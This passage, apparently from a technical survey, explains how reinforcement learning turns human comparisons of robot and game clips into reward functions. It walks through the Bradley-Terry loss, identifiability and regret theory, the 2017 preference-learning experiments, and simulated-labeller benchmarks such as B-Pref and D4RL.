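Recording "cannot compare" as a tie can make a person's answers contradict each other. For example, suppose the robot in clip A places a can in four seconds but brushes against another can on the way, while in clip B it takes seven seconds and touches nothing. A person may be unable to say which is better. Clip C is the same as A except that it takes three and a half seconds, and the person can't rank C against B either. If both answers are recorded as ties, they imply that A, B and C have equal total rewards. But the person prefers C to A, since it is faster and otherwise the same, so no set of total rewards can fit all three answers.

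Wirth and colleagues note that a single numerical score for trajectories is guaranteed to exist only if there are no incomparable pairs. Many algorithms assume this, and some treat both incomparable pairs and ties as if each trajectory were equally likely to be preferred. Dropping an incomparable pair avoids the contradiction, but then the program learns nothing from it about how much speed to trade for safety. An engineer who writes a reward by hand gets stuck on the same question, and comparisons can answer it only if people can choose between the fast clip and the safe one.

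## The case from mathematics: how a choice between two clips becomes a reward function

A person's choice between two clips provides a single bit, but a reinforcement learning algorithm needs a number for every state and action. Researchers convert these choices into numbers with a short calculation that works for many kinds of task and almost any learning algorithm. Its convenience may be a second reason that comparisons are used more than other kinds of feedback.

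### From an answer to a push on the scores

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, set out the version that most researchers now follow. The score of a clip A with k steps is the sum of the reward model's outputs, written r̂:

R(A) = r̂(s₁, a₁) + r̂(s₂, a₂) + … + r̂(sₖ, aₖ)

The sum has no discount factor, so a good moment counts the same whether it comes early or late in the clip. Wirth and colleagues explain that the expert shouldn't have to think about how rewards decay over time.

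The Bradley-Terry model turns two scores into the probability that the person picks A:

P(A over B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp R(A) gives the second form, which depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give a probability of one half. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, since the gap between two players' points predicts how often the stronger one wins.

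Suppose the current reward model gives R(A) = 2 to a clip of a nearly complete backflip and R(B) = 1 to a clip of a half-turn. The predicted probability that the person chooses A is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹) = 0.731. The program then scores this prediction with the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice. The loss is −ln 0.731 = 0.313 if the person chose A and −ln 0.269 = 1.313 if the person chose B.

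Training adjusts the network to reduce the total loss over all answers. The loss from one answer changes with R(A) at the rate P − y and with R(B) at the opposite rate, where y is 1 if the person chose A and 0 if they chose B. If P is 0.731 and the person chose A, the rate for R(A) is 0.731 − 1 = −0.269, so training pushes R(A) up and R(B) down with a strength of 0.269. If they chose B, training pushes R(A) down and R(B) up with a strength of 0.731. Surprising answers therefore change the scores more than expected ones. If the person answered "equally good", y is one half, and training pulls the two scores together with a strength of 0.231.

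People sometimes press the wrong button even when one clip is far better. If the scores differ by 10, a wrong answer has a loss of 10 under the plain formula, and training may distort many other scores to reduce it. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which changes the predicted probability to 0.9P + 0.05. This caps the prediction at 95%, so the same mistake has a loss of only about 3.

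Other curves would also work. Wirth and colleagues list seven functions that researchers have used to link score differences to answers. Several early algorithms used the ranking support vector machine, whose loss after a choice of A is 1 − (R(A) − R(B)), or zero if that is negative. In the example the gap is already 1, so choosing A would change nothing. The logistic loss would still push the scores apart, but less strongly as the gap grows.

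### What the calculation makes easy

The person never has to invent a number, because the program chooses the scale. Contradictory answers don't break the method, because the model predicts probabilities and allows for some unlikely choices. The fitted function can also score behaviour that nobody has judged. Once the program has computed rewards, the rest is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. Christiano and colleagues used one standard algorithm for Atari games and another for simulated robots, and kept nearly all the settings that had worked with ordinary rewards, though they favoured algorithms that cope well with a changing reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, still teaches comparing, fitting a reward model and then optimising a policy as the standard pipeline.

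But most of these advantages come from having a reward model, and a program can fit one to ratings too, by adjusting the network until each clip's total predicted reward is close to the grade a person gave it. It could do this by minimising the squared difference, for example. That model would also score new behaviour, average out random errors and work with any reinforcement learning algorithm. The only advantage specific to comparisons is that people don't have to grade on a scale, so this part of the mathematical case depends on how badly people's scales drift.

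### Treating other feedback as a choice

A stronger mathematical argument is that one formula can cover many kinds of feedback. The conversions by Wirth and colleagues imply that the Bradley-Terry formula can treat a preference for action a over action b in state s as a comparison of two one-step clips, with scores r̂(s, a) and r̂(s, b).

This conversion is formally correct but can change the meaning of the answer. If the person prefers "push off" because it will lead to a better flip, the one-step formula still gives pushing off itself a higher reward, and the agent may learn to push off repeatedly to collect it. A program could avoid this by replacing the reward with the expected return Q(s, a), but then it has to estimate what the person thinks will happen next.

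Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, extended the idea from comparisons to almost anything a person does around a robot. They treat each act as a choice c from a set of options C. A second ingredient, the grounding function ψ, maps each option to the robot behaviour it stands for. The probability of the person's choice is then

P(c | r, C) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(c′)))

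where r gives the total reward of a behaviour and the sum in the denominator runs over every option c′ in C. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. With two clips as the options and β = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula again.

A person who sees a robot about to cross a rug can press its off button or leave it alone. Pressing the button stands for the path so far followed by standing still, and leaving it alone stands for the path the robot would have taken. If the reward model currently gives a total of −1 to stopping and −4 to crossing, and β is 1, the predicted probability of pressing is 1 / (1 + e⁻³), or 95%. When the person presses the button, the program can use the press exactly as it would use a choice between two clips, and it learns to predict a lower reward for crossing the rug.

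The table shows how Jeon and colleagues convert several kinds of feedback.

| Feedback | Options open to the person | Behaviour each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two clips on screen | The clip itself |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory they could have performed | The trajectory itself |
| Correction | Every push they could have given the robot's arm | The robot's path, bent smoothly to fit the push |
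| Stop | Pressing the button or leaving it | Standing still from then on, or carrying on |
| Praise or punishment | Praising or punishing | What the robot did, or what the person had expected it to do |
| Instruction | Every instruction that fits the setting | Any trajectory that obeys the instruction, all equally likely |

Workers who trained virtual dogs gave less praise for a step they already expected, which fits the row on praise and punishment. The conversion treats their feedback as a comparison with an imagined trajectory, so it needs no fixed scale.

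If every kind of feedback fits one formula, a program can also combine the kinds by multiplying their probabilities, provided that each piece of feedback depends only on the reward and not on the other pieces. The program can even request whichever kind should be most informative. In experiments by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were most informative at first, and comparisons became more useful later, for fine-tuning. One reason is that a demonstration selects from more options. Picking one of 1,024 possible trajectories can provide up to ten bits of information, while picking one of two provides at most one. Another reason is that a comparison can't show the value of something both options share. If two routes across a room both reach the goal, comparing them may show that the rug is off limits but can't show that reaching the goal is good.

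Comparisons do have an advantage, because researchers know exactly which options the person considered. For a demonstration or a correction, they have to guess, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can lead to a worse reward. Someone who steers a robot clumsily through half a backflip may have had no way to produce a whole one, but the formula would still treat the attempt as a choice over every better flip. This is a good reason to trust comparisons more, but not to discard other feedback that the same formula can use.

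### Which step earned the choice?

The cross-entropy loss depends only on the totals R(A) and R(B), so when a person chooses A, it pushes up the reward for every step in that clip equally, including the take-off, the rotation and any pointless twitch of the leg. The reward for the twitch comes back down only if the twitch also appears in clips that people reject.

Clip totals alone can fail to determine the rewards of single steps. Suppose that in all the clips so far, the robot either completes a take-off, a rotation and a landing or manages none of them. One reward function gives 3 points for the landing and nothing for the rest, while another gives 1 point for each stage. Both give a full flip 3 points, so comparing these clips cannot distinguish the two functions. Adding a clip that ends after the take-off and rotation can distinguish them, because its total is 0 under the first function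 and 2 under the second. The difference matters for training because only the second function rewards a robot that has learned to take off but not yet to land.

Some early algorithms avoided the problem by learning a score for the whole trajectory and searching directly for policies with high scores. According to Wirth and colleagues, splitting the score into rewards for single steps allows the use of standard reinforcement learning, but requires the Markov assumption that a step's worth depends only on the current state and action. A viewer who marks a robot down for making the same hop a third time violates this assumption unless the state records the earlier hops. Another approach needed fewer answers because it assumed that every step contributed equally to the result, but many tasks don't fit that assumption.

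Shorter clips narrow down which steps could have earned the judgement. With yes-or-no feedback, they also shrink a factor in the bounds on regret, which is the total reward an agent loses, over all its episodes, by not using the best policy from the start. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (2025) analyses an agent that receives feedback on each of m equal segments of an episode with H steps. The factor is exp(H·r_max / 2m), where r_max is the largest reward for a step. For 24 steps worth at most 1 each, it is about 160,000 with one segment, 20 with four segments and less than 2 with twenty-four.

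This is because the logistic curve is steep in the middle and flat at the ends. Over a long stretch of behaviour, the total reward can reach the flat part, where the answer is almost certain and gives little information about exactly how good the behaviour was. A short segment keeps the total in the steep part. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (2026) confirms this pattern in simulations and finds that segments of equal length work best, while one very long segment is especially harmful.

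If the agent instead receives each segment's total reward as a number, cutting the episode more finely hardly helps in either analysis. The yes-or-no feedback in this work judges segments individually, so the bounds don't apply exactly to pairs of clips. But comparisons between pairs rely on the same curve, and the result suggests that short clips partly make up for a weakness that one-bit answers have and numerical scores don't. With shorter clips, though, the viewer has to answer more questions.

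### Many rewards fit the same answers

Even unlimited comparisons may leave several reward functions that explain them equally well. The simplest case is a constant added to the reward of every step. If both clips have 20 steps, adding 0.1 to each step raises both totals by 2 and leaves the predicted probability at 0.731, so comparisons of equally long clips can't determine the constant. If clip A has 30 steps and clip B has 20, the same addition raises the totals by 3 and 2, the gap grows from 1 to 2, and the probability becomes 0.881. Christiano and colleagues used equally long clips and shifted the predicted rewards to an average of zero.

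The constant has no effect on the best policy if every episode lasts equally long. But if an episode ends when the robot falls, a positive constant rewards the robot for staying upright, and a large negative one rewards it for falling quickly. The designer's choice of constant can then determine what the robot learns, even though people's answers give no basis for that choice.

Doubling all the rewards also moves the probability from 0.731 to 0.881, so researchers can infer the scale from the answers, but the best policy stays the same because every policy's return doubles. The scale can still cause a problem during fitting if people always choose the clip with the higher score. Doubling the rewards then reduces the loss on a choice of A from 0.313 to 0.127, and doubling them again reduces it further, so the rewards would grow forever without some penalty on large values.

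A person who makes mistakes can therefore reveal more about their reward function than one who never does. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* by working out which changes to a reward function would leave all the answers the same. Perfect answers reveal only the order of the trajectories. If errors follow the logistic curve exactly, their frequency also reveals how far apart the trajectories are in reward. For example, if a person picks A over B 73.1% of the time, their reward for A must be 1 higher than for B.

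The size of the gaps matters whenever chance affects the outcome. Zhang, Wei and Ying (2024) give an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, shown here with numbers added. A risky action earns 10 with probability one in ten and 0.9 otherwise, which averages 1.81. A safe action always earns 1. Someone who compares individual trajectories without error will prefer the safe one in 90% of pairs, even though the risky action is much better on average. Someone with logistic errors will choose the safe one only about 47% of the time, because they are nearly indifferent between 1 and 0.9 but almost never reject a 10, so their errors lead a majority vote to favor the better action.

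Zhang and colleagues avoid relying on mistakes by asking the person to compare the averages of two batches. With seven trajectories in each batch, the risky action wins just over half the time, since a batch contains at least one 10 with probability 52%. But the person has to watch fourteen trajectories and add up their rewards correctly to give one bit of information.

Some of the ambiguity is harmless. For example, one could add points for every centimetre the robot rises and subtract the same number for every centimetre it sinks. Attempts that start and end in the same standing position score the same with or without this change, so comparing them can't detect it. The change is an example of potential shaping, which never alters the best policy. Skalse and colleagues show that comparisons of full trajectories can't rule out such changes, but comparisons of fragments can if they cover every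 possible fragment, including single steps. They stress that this result depends on unlimited data and exactly logistic errors.

The same analysis shows that comparisons have an advantage over demonstrations when a reward learned in one environment has to work in another. An expert's behaviour reveals which actions are good on average in the training environment, but not how much each possible result of an action is worth. If the robot's feet grip less well in the new environment, the probabilities of the results change and the old averages no longer hold. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward learned from demonstrations can be arbitrarily wrong wherever the dynamics have changed. Comparisons of fragments can show how much each individual result is worth, except for results that never occur in training.

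*A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) handles the ambiguity by keeping a set of rewards. Each answer becomes a linear constraint, such as R(A) ≥ R(B), with no assumption about how often people err. The paper also gives an example in which fitting the Bradley-Terry model leads to a bad policy and its own method finds the best one. But a reward of zero everywhere satisfies every such constraint, so the designer needs a further rule to pick a useful reward. The Bradley-Terry fit rules out the zero reward more naturally, because that reward would predict every choice at 50% and have a loss of 0.693 per answer.

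### What theorists have proved

For years researchers used comparisons with few guarantees that the agent would learn a good policy. Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021), in *Dueling RL*, gave one of the first tight guarantees for comparisons of trajectories. In each of T rounds, their agent runs two policies and learns only which of the two trajectories was preferred. Its regret is the average shortfall of the two policies against the best policy, summed over the rounds. Pacchiano and colleagues proved that regret grows no faster than √T, apart from logarithmic factors, so running four times as many rounds roughly halves the bound on the average shortfall per round. This holds whether or not the agent knows in advance how its actions change the state, although the bound also grows with the number of states and the length of the trajectories.

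The proof assumes that people's errors follow the logistic curve and that a trajectory's score is a weighted sum of d known features, such as its maximum height or total rotation, with unknown weights. The score doesn't have to be a sum over single steps, so the result doesn't need the Markov assumption. But someone must choose suitable features beforehand, which is part of the work that comparisons were supposed to save.

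Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, asked what a program can learn from n comparisons already collected. They assume the reward is a weighted sum of d known features. The error in the fitted weights shrinks like √(d/n), so halving it takes four times as many comparisons. The same rate holds for choices between single actions and between whole trajectories.

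But an accurate fit doesn't guarantee a good policy. Zhu and colleagues constructed cases in which a policy that maximizes the fitted reward stays at least 0.1 below the best one on average, however many comparisons the program has. The error measure in the first result gives little weight to behaviour that is rare in the data, whereas maximizing the fitted reward may lead the policy to that behaviour. Suppose the data contain thousands of ordinary flips and one sideways leap that happened to win its comparison. The fit may give the leap a very high reward, and the policy will then leap sideways every time.

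The remedy, called pessimism, is to reduce the estimated reward of behaviour that the comparisons barely cover, then pick the policy with the highest estimate after the reduction. Zhu and colleagues proved that this policy's shortfall shrinks like √(d/n) if the data cover the behaviour of a good policy well enough. They suggest that the penalty for straying from the original model, which is common in language model training, can have a similar effect.

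Comparisons contain less information than rewards, because anyone who knows the rewards can work out the comparisons. In *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) studied how much harder this makes learning. They designed an interface that lets an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm use comparisons as if they were rewards.

1. The interface stores one reference trajectory and a set of reward functions that are still consistent with the answers.
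2. When the algorithm asks for the reward of a new trajectory, the interface checks whether the remaining functions roughly agree on how much better it is than the reference.
3. If they agree, the interface returns that value without asking anyone.
4. If they disagree, it asks for the same comparison with the reference many times and converts the share of wins into a number. A share of 73.1% becomes a reward of 1 relative to the reference.
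5. It then discards the reward functions that don't fit this number.

Wang and colleagues proved that the algorithm needs no more trials than it would with ordinary rewards. The number of questions people must answer depends on how complicated the reward is and how accurate the policy must be, but not on how many trials the algorithm runs. This supports the practical argument that a robot can practise for a long time with few answers from people.

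The number of questions can still be very large. The bound contains the factor 1/α², where α is the slope of the logistic curve at its flattest point in the range of possible score differences. If two trajectories can differ by at most 1, α is 0.197 and the factor is about 26. If they can differ by 10, the factor is about 485 million, because the comparisons would have to distinguish a trajectory that wins 99.995% of the time from one that wins slightly more often. The range usually grows with the length of the trajectories, so the number of questions can grow exponentially with length.

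The proof also requires the program to know the curve that links score differences to answers. Wang and colleagues show that it can be impossible to identify the best policy even when the curve is known to be one of two candidates. It can also be impossible when the answers contain no mistakes, which agrees with the result by Skalse and colleagues. Repeating a comparison many times is also unrealistic, because a person who remembers the pair will probably give the same answer again, even if it was a mistake.

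If people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no reward function can represent their preferences. Wang and colleagues therefore look for the von Neumann winner instead of the best policy. This is a policy, or a random mixture of policies, that wins at least half the time on average against every other policy. They find it by making two copies of the agent compete to produce the behavior the person prefers. Their method removes the assumptions about scores and curves but gives up the simple reward function that made the standard method convenient.

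Zhang and colleagues found another way to do without a reward model. Their algorithm starts at the last step of the task and works backwards, using comparisons of batches to find the best action in each state. They conclude that learning from comparisons is not significantly harder than learning from rewards. However, their bound grows with the cube of the number of actions, while the bound they cite for a comparable reward-based algorithm grows linearly. With four actions, that factor is 64 instead of 4, and their bound also grows in proportion to the batch size.

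Since 2025, several theorists have worked on the problem that the number of comparisons needed can grow exponentially with the size of score differences. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) removes this exponential growth by bounding preference regret. This measure sums, over all rounds, how far the best policy's probability of beating the agent's policy exceeds one half, so each round adds at most one half, however large the difference in reward. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses the same measure and still assumes the Bradley-Terry model.

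*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) removes the exponential factor, but learning is slower. Its regret grows like T raised to the power (β + 1)/(β + 2), where β is the strength of the penalty for straying from the original policy. With β = 1, the power is two thirds, which gives 10,000 after a million rounds, compared with 1,000 for √T. But if rewards range up to 10, the older √T bounds also carry a factor of about e¹⁰, or 22,000, which makes the slower rate far better in practice. The paper conjectures that some slowdown is unavoidable.

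*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves the fastest rate, with regret growing no faster than the logarithm of T. Earlier work had implied a rate of √T for general preferences, including circular ones. At T = 10,000 rounds, √T is 100 and the natural logarithm of T is about 9, though the constants in front of them differ. The agent reaches this rate by acting on its current best estimate, without deliberately trying uncertain options. In this setting the agent sees a prompt and gives one complete response, as a language model does, so, unlike a robot learning a backflip from clips, it never has to work out which of many steps led to the choice.

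## The case from precedent: one experiment, simulated labellers and shared benchmarks

Comparisons may also be the most common form of feedback because one group made them work early, published a method that others could copy, and showed how to test it without human labellers. Later researchers would then have kept comparing clips because the code, the test tasks and the results they had to beat were all based on comparisons. Economists call this path dependence, where an early choice becomes easier to keep than to change, whether or not it was the best one.

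Few people have made this argument in print about trajectory comparisons. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) probably come closest in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, where they warn that "vestigial assumptions inherited from earlier technologies" can return as blind spots in RLHF. They note that the RLHF literature rarely mentions inverse reinforcement learning, a closely related field that infers rewards from an agent's behaviour, and they attribute this mainly to how engineers arrived at a stable method. But they write about language models, and they worry mostly about treating human preferences as one fixed reward. Applying their point to pairs of robot clips is an inference, and it depends on how later researchers reused the 2017 experiment.

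### The experiment of 2017

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind took much of their method from earlier papers. Like Akrour and colleagues, they fitted a reward to comparisons and trained the agent on it. Like Wilson and colleagues, they asked about short segments. Akrour's group worked on small problems, with at most four degrees of freedom and a reward built from hand-written features. Christiano's team used neural networks on simulated bodies with dozens of degrees of freedom and on Atari video games. They collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group but used less than ten times as much human time, because people judged clips and not whole trajectories. OpenAI also presented the work as a scaled-up version of existing ideas in its announcement, *Learning from human preferences*.

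Wilson's pairs of trajectories began in the same state. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues usually paired clips that began in different states, because a complex simulation can't easily be reset to any given state. They acknowledged that this made people's answers harder to interpret, but relied on their results to show that the method still worked.

The clips lasted one to two seconds. People needed some time to understand even a very short clip, but for longer clips the time they took grew in proportion to the length. The team chose roughly the shortest length at which this steady growth had begun. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and then spent three to five seconds on an average query. The rate of queries fell during training, to about half each time the number of training steps doubled.

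People gave 700 answers for each of eight simulated robot tasks, which takes less than an hour per task at that pace. The agents trained on these answers never saw the tasks' true rewards, but they nearly matched agents that did, although their learning was less stable. Other agents were trained on answers computed by a program. Depending on the task, a human answer was between half as useful as a computed one and equally useful, except on a walking robot task called Ant, where human answers worked clearly better. The instructions for Ant had told people to prefer a robot that was standing upright, which turned out to be a useful hint.

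The seven Atari games took 5,500 human answers each and gave more mixed results. With 3,300 computed answers, the agents matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong, while on Breakout and Space Invaders they improved a lot but did not catch up. Human answers usually worked as well as the same number of computed ones or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer computed ones. The team suspected that human answers fell short because of mistakes, disagreements between contractors working on the same run, and contractors who answered in bursts and so judged too many clips from the same stage of training.

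How well human feedback worked depended on the game. In Enduro, a driving game, an agent that moves at random rarely overtakes another car, so it seldom earns the points it needs to learn from. People rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and the agent trained on their feedback beat the one trained on the real score. In Qbert, the agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level. Christiano and colleagues thought that short clips of this game might be too confusing to judge.

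The researchers then taught behaviours for which no reward existed. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 answers given in under an hour. A two-legged robot learned to run on one leg from 800 answers, and an Enduro agent learned to stay level with other cars from about 1,300. The researchers gave all these answers themselves, and they also labelled two of the eight robot tasks because they were short of time. The backflip shows what a well-informed teacher can do in an hour, but the contractors' work on the other six robot tasks is better evidence about ordinary users. However, each human result comes from a single training run, while the results with computed answers are averages of three or five runs.

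Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 answers took about five hours and cost $36 at the US minimum wage, while the day of computing for an Atari game cost about $25. They concluded that reducing the number of answers further would already bring little benefit. Another laboratory could use the same method for roughly $60 a run.

The method needed someone to keep comparing trajectories throughout training. In one test, all the comparisons were collected at the start, when the agent was still moving more or less at random, and the reward model captured only part of the goal. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it kept the same rally going indefinitely. Scheduling contractors throughout training is awkward, which is one reason to have a program make the comparisons instead.

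### Comparisons against exact scores

Christiano and colleagues also tested comparisons against scores, again using a program instead of people to label the clips. In the usual version, the program indicated which of two clips had the higher total reward. In the other, it gave each clip's exact total, and the reward model learned to predict these totals by minimising squared error. Comparisons did much better on the robot tasks, even though exact totals contain more information. On Atari, the two versions often performed quite differently, but neither was consistently better.

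The researchers' explanation is that robot rewards vary widely in size. An invented example shows why this could matter. Suppose one clip is worth 100 and the model predicts 90, while another is worth 1 and the model predicts 5. The squared errors are 100 and 16, so training puts more weight on correcting the first. But the prediction of 90 may already rank its clip above all the others, whereas the prediction of 5 ranks its clip above a slightly better one that is worth 3 and predicted correctly. The comparison loss puts more weight on the second kind of error. It is practically zero if the model predicts 90 for the better clip and 20 for its rival, but about 2.1 if the model predicts 5 for the worse clip and 3 for the better one.

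On Atari, the team clipped the rewards, so the model in effect had to predict only whether they were positive or negative. Clipping removed large differences in reward size, and comparisons had no clear advantage there.

The test therefore isolates the problem of fitting a reward model to numbers on an uneven scale. It can't show whether people find comparing easier than scoring, because no person gave a score and a program's scale never drifts. It is also a poor guide to how well a model would learn from human ratings, because a grade from one to ten has a limited range, much like the clipped Atari rewards, and squared error is only one way to fit it. Kharyal and colleagues, for instance, take one clip from each grade, rank the clips by their predicted returns, and penalise the difference between each clip's rank and its grade, so a few very large returns can't dominate the fitting.

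The team said they chose comparisons mainly because people gave them more consistently than scores, especially for the robots. An experiment with a program can neither support nor refute this separate reason.

### A program in place of the person

Most of the tests in the 2017 paper used a program in place of a human labeller. Standard test tasks come with a reward written by engineers, which the experimenter hides from the agent. When the algorithm requests a comparison, the program adds up the hidden reward over each clip and picks the clip with the higher total. If a running robot earns reward for forward speed, and the two clips total 41 and 38, the program picks the first. If the totals are equal, as often happens in Atari clips where nobody scores, it reports a tie.

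After training, the experimenter uses the same hidden reward to measure how well the agent performs. This isn't possible with a human teacher, because nobody can read off the reward function in the person's head. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) give this as a reason for using simulated labellers in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for preference-based reinforcement learning. They also call real human input "prohibitive" for testing many algorithms quickly.

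A rough calculation supports using simulated labellers. Testing two algorithms with six kinds of labeller on four tasks, ten times each, takes 480 training runs. If each run needs 1,000 answers and a person takes four seconds over each, the experiment needs about 533 hours of human work. A program can answer the same questions almost for free. It also labels in the same way for every algorithm, so more careful labelling can't explain why one does better. A second laboratory can repeat the whole test without recruiting anyone.

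To make the substitute fair, Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty for large motor forces from the standard robot rewards, because a person watching a video can't see those forces. They also stopped episodes from ending when a robot fell over, since the agent could learn something about the goal from the ending. Both changes were meant to make the agent learn the goal from the comparisons.

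Simulated labellers became routine. Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, call them a common protocol but argue that researchers should also test with real people. *Binary Reward Labeling* (2024) describes the practice in a way typical of later papers. It generates its preferences by "standard techniques" and cites the 2017 experiment as one of the sources.

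The drawback is that the simulation builds in the assumption the reward model relies on, that people choose between clips by their total reward. Real people may not choose this way. In the user study in *Residual Reward Models* (2025), most labellers preferred the clip with the lower total in some pairs because it looked less clumsy.

### Labellers that make mistakes on purpose

Lee and colleagues wanted simulated labellers that behaved a little more like people. Their benchmark begins with the perfect labeller of earlier work and spoils it in five ways. It first gives each clip of H steps a score

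S = γ^(H−1) r₁ + γ^(H−2) r₂ + … + r_H

where r₁ to r_H are the hidden rewards. With γ = 1, every step counts equally. With a smaller γ, the last steps count most, as they might for a viewer who mainly remembers how a clip ended. The labeller then chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula, after multiplying the difference between the two scores by a number β. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the errors disappear. Each labeller in the table changes one setting and leaves the others perfect.

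| Labeller | What it does | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the clip with the higher total | β infinite, γ = 1 |
| Stoc | Picks by chance, with better odds for the better clip | β = 1 |
| Mistake | Gives the wrong answer one time in ten | 10% of answers reversed |
| Skip | Discards the query if both totals are too low | A minimum total |
| Equal | Declares a tie if the totals are close | A minimum difference |
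| Myopic | Gives more weight to the end of the clip | γ = 0.9 |

For the Myopic labeller, a reward ten steps before the end of the clip counts about a third as much as one in the last step, and a reward 22 steps before the end counts about a tenth as much.

In the benchmark's four tasks, a two-legged and a four-legged robot learn to walk, and a robot arm learns to press a button and to sweep an object into a hole. Lee and colleagues trained agents on them with an updated version of the 2017 algorithm and with PEBBLE, a later algorithm that lets the agent explore by itself before the first query. They scored the walking tasks by dividing each agent's return by that of an agent trained on the true reward, and the arm tasks by how often the arm succeeded.

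PEBBLE did better in most cases. Both algorithms performed fairly well with the Oracle, Skip and Equal labellers but often did badly with Mistake and Stoc, the two that can give plainly wrong answers. Even a 10% error rate hurt performance, and softening every answer slightly during fitting, a common remedy, didn't help.

On the four-legged robot, agents learned more from the Skip and Equal labellers than from the Oracle. The Oracle, a perfect labeller, has to pick a winner even when two clips barely differ, and the reward model then has to separate them. This may be why labelling some pairs as ties was more useful than always picking the better clip, though the experiment didn't test this explanation.

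The benchmark also let researchers test ways of choosing queries. On the four-legged robot, choosing pairs about which the reward models were uncertain worked best. The Equal labeller declared more of these pairs to be ties, but the agents still earned higher returns. Pairs chosen to cover as many different situations as possible did no better than random pairs and took longer to select. Asking more questions early or late in training made little difference on most tasks. The 2017 team had found that choosing pairs on which its reward models disagreed worsened performance on some tasks, so the advantage of choosing uncertain pairs probably depends on the task.

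Experiments of this kind need hundreds of runs, so they would be hard to run with contractors. But a benchmark also influences which problems researchers work on. Lee and colleagues ended by calling for algorithms that cope better with wrong labels, and others responded. *RIME* (2024) proposes such an algorithm and tests it with B-Pref's simulated labellers. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) reverses 10%, 20% or 40% of the answers at random and measures how well its method performs. Random reversals are easy to program and have become a standard way to simulate human error, but they don't represent consistent mistakes, such as those of a labeller who regularly overlooks collisions.

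Papers reuse even small settings. The Equal labeller declares a tie when the total rewards of two clips differ by less than a tenth of the current agent's average total over a clip of that length. If the clip has 25 steps and the agent earns 5 a step, the threshold is 25 × 5 × 0.1 = 12.5. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) fixes its threshold at 12.5 for clips of 25 steps and justifies it by this calculation. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses 25 steps and 12.5. This reuse is fine and makes results easier to compare. It also means that anyone studying comparisons can take the tasks, the labellers and even the threshold from earlier work.

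### Test tasks that hardly need a reward

Much recent work uses offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from stored trajectories and never acts during training. D4RL, a popular dataset, contains recordings of simulated robots, mazes, traffic and a kitchen, made by policies of varying skill. To study comparisons, researchers hide the recorded rewards, cut clips out of the recordings, use the hidden rewards to generate comparisons between the clips, and fit a reward model to those comparisons. The agent then trains on the recordings with the model's rewards in place of the true ones.

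In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) checked whether these tasks need a good reward. They replaced every reward in a dataset with zero, or with the dataset's average reward, so that no behaviour earned more than any other, and then trained agents as usual. The table gives some of their results for one algorithm, advantage-weighted regression.

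| Dataset | True reward | Average everywhere | Zero everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, medium size | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 |
| Traffic merging, random driving | 160.3 | 85.2 | 85.6 |
| Two-legged runner, medium skill | 4,096.0 | 3,984.4 | 3,898.3 |
| One-legged hopper, medium skill | 1,152.1 | 1,192.8 | 963.6 |
| One-legged hopper, expert | 571.7 | 617.2 | 427.6 |

An uninformative reward made the agent perform very badly in the maze but lowered the runner's score by less than 5%. On four of the five hopper datasets, agents trained on the constant average reward did better than agents trained on the true reward. Shin and colleagues measured the fall in score as a share of the gap between the true reward and the worst alternative, and considered a dataset suitable if the fall was at least 20%. Only five of the 17 datasets met this threshold.

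Part of the reason is that many offline algorithms come close to copying the recorded behaviour. Advantage-weighted regression imitates the recorded actions, giving more weight to those that led to more reward. If every reward is zero, the weights are equal and the agent only copies. Copying works well if an expert made the recordings, but it fails in the maze data because the recorded agent wandered between random destinations and the learner has to know which one matters.

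Copying can't be the whole explanation. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Li, Misra and colleagues trained agents on zero rewards, random rewards and the true rewards with their signs reversed. On some datasets, these agents clearly beat both the policy that produced the data and an agent that copied it. The effect appeared with several algorithms on dozens of datasets.

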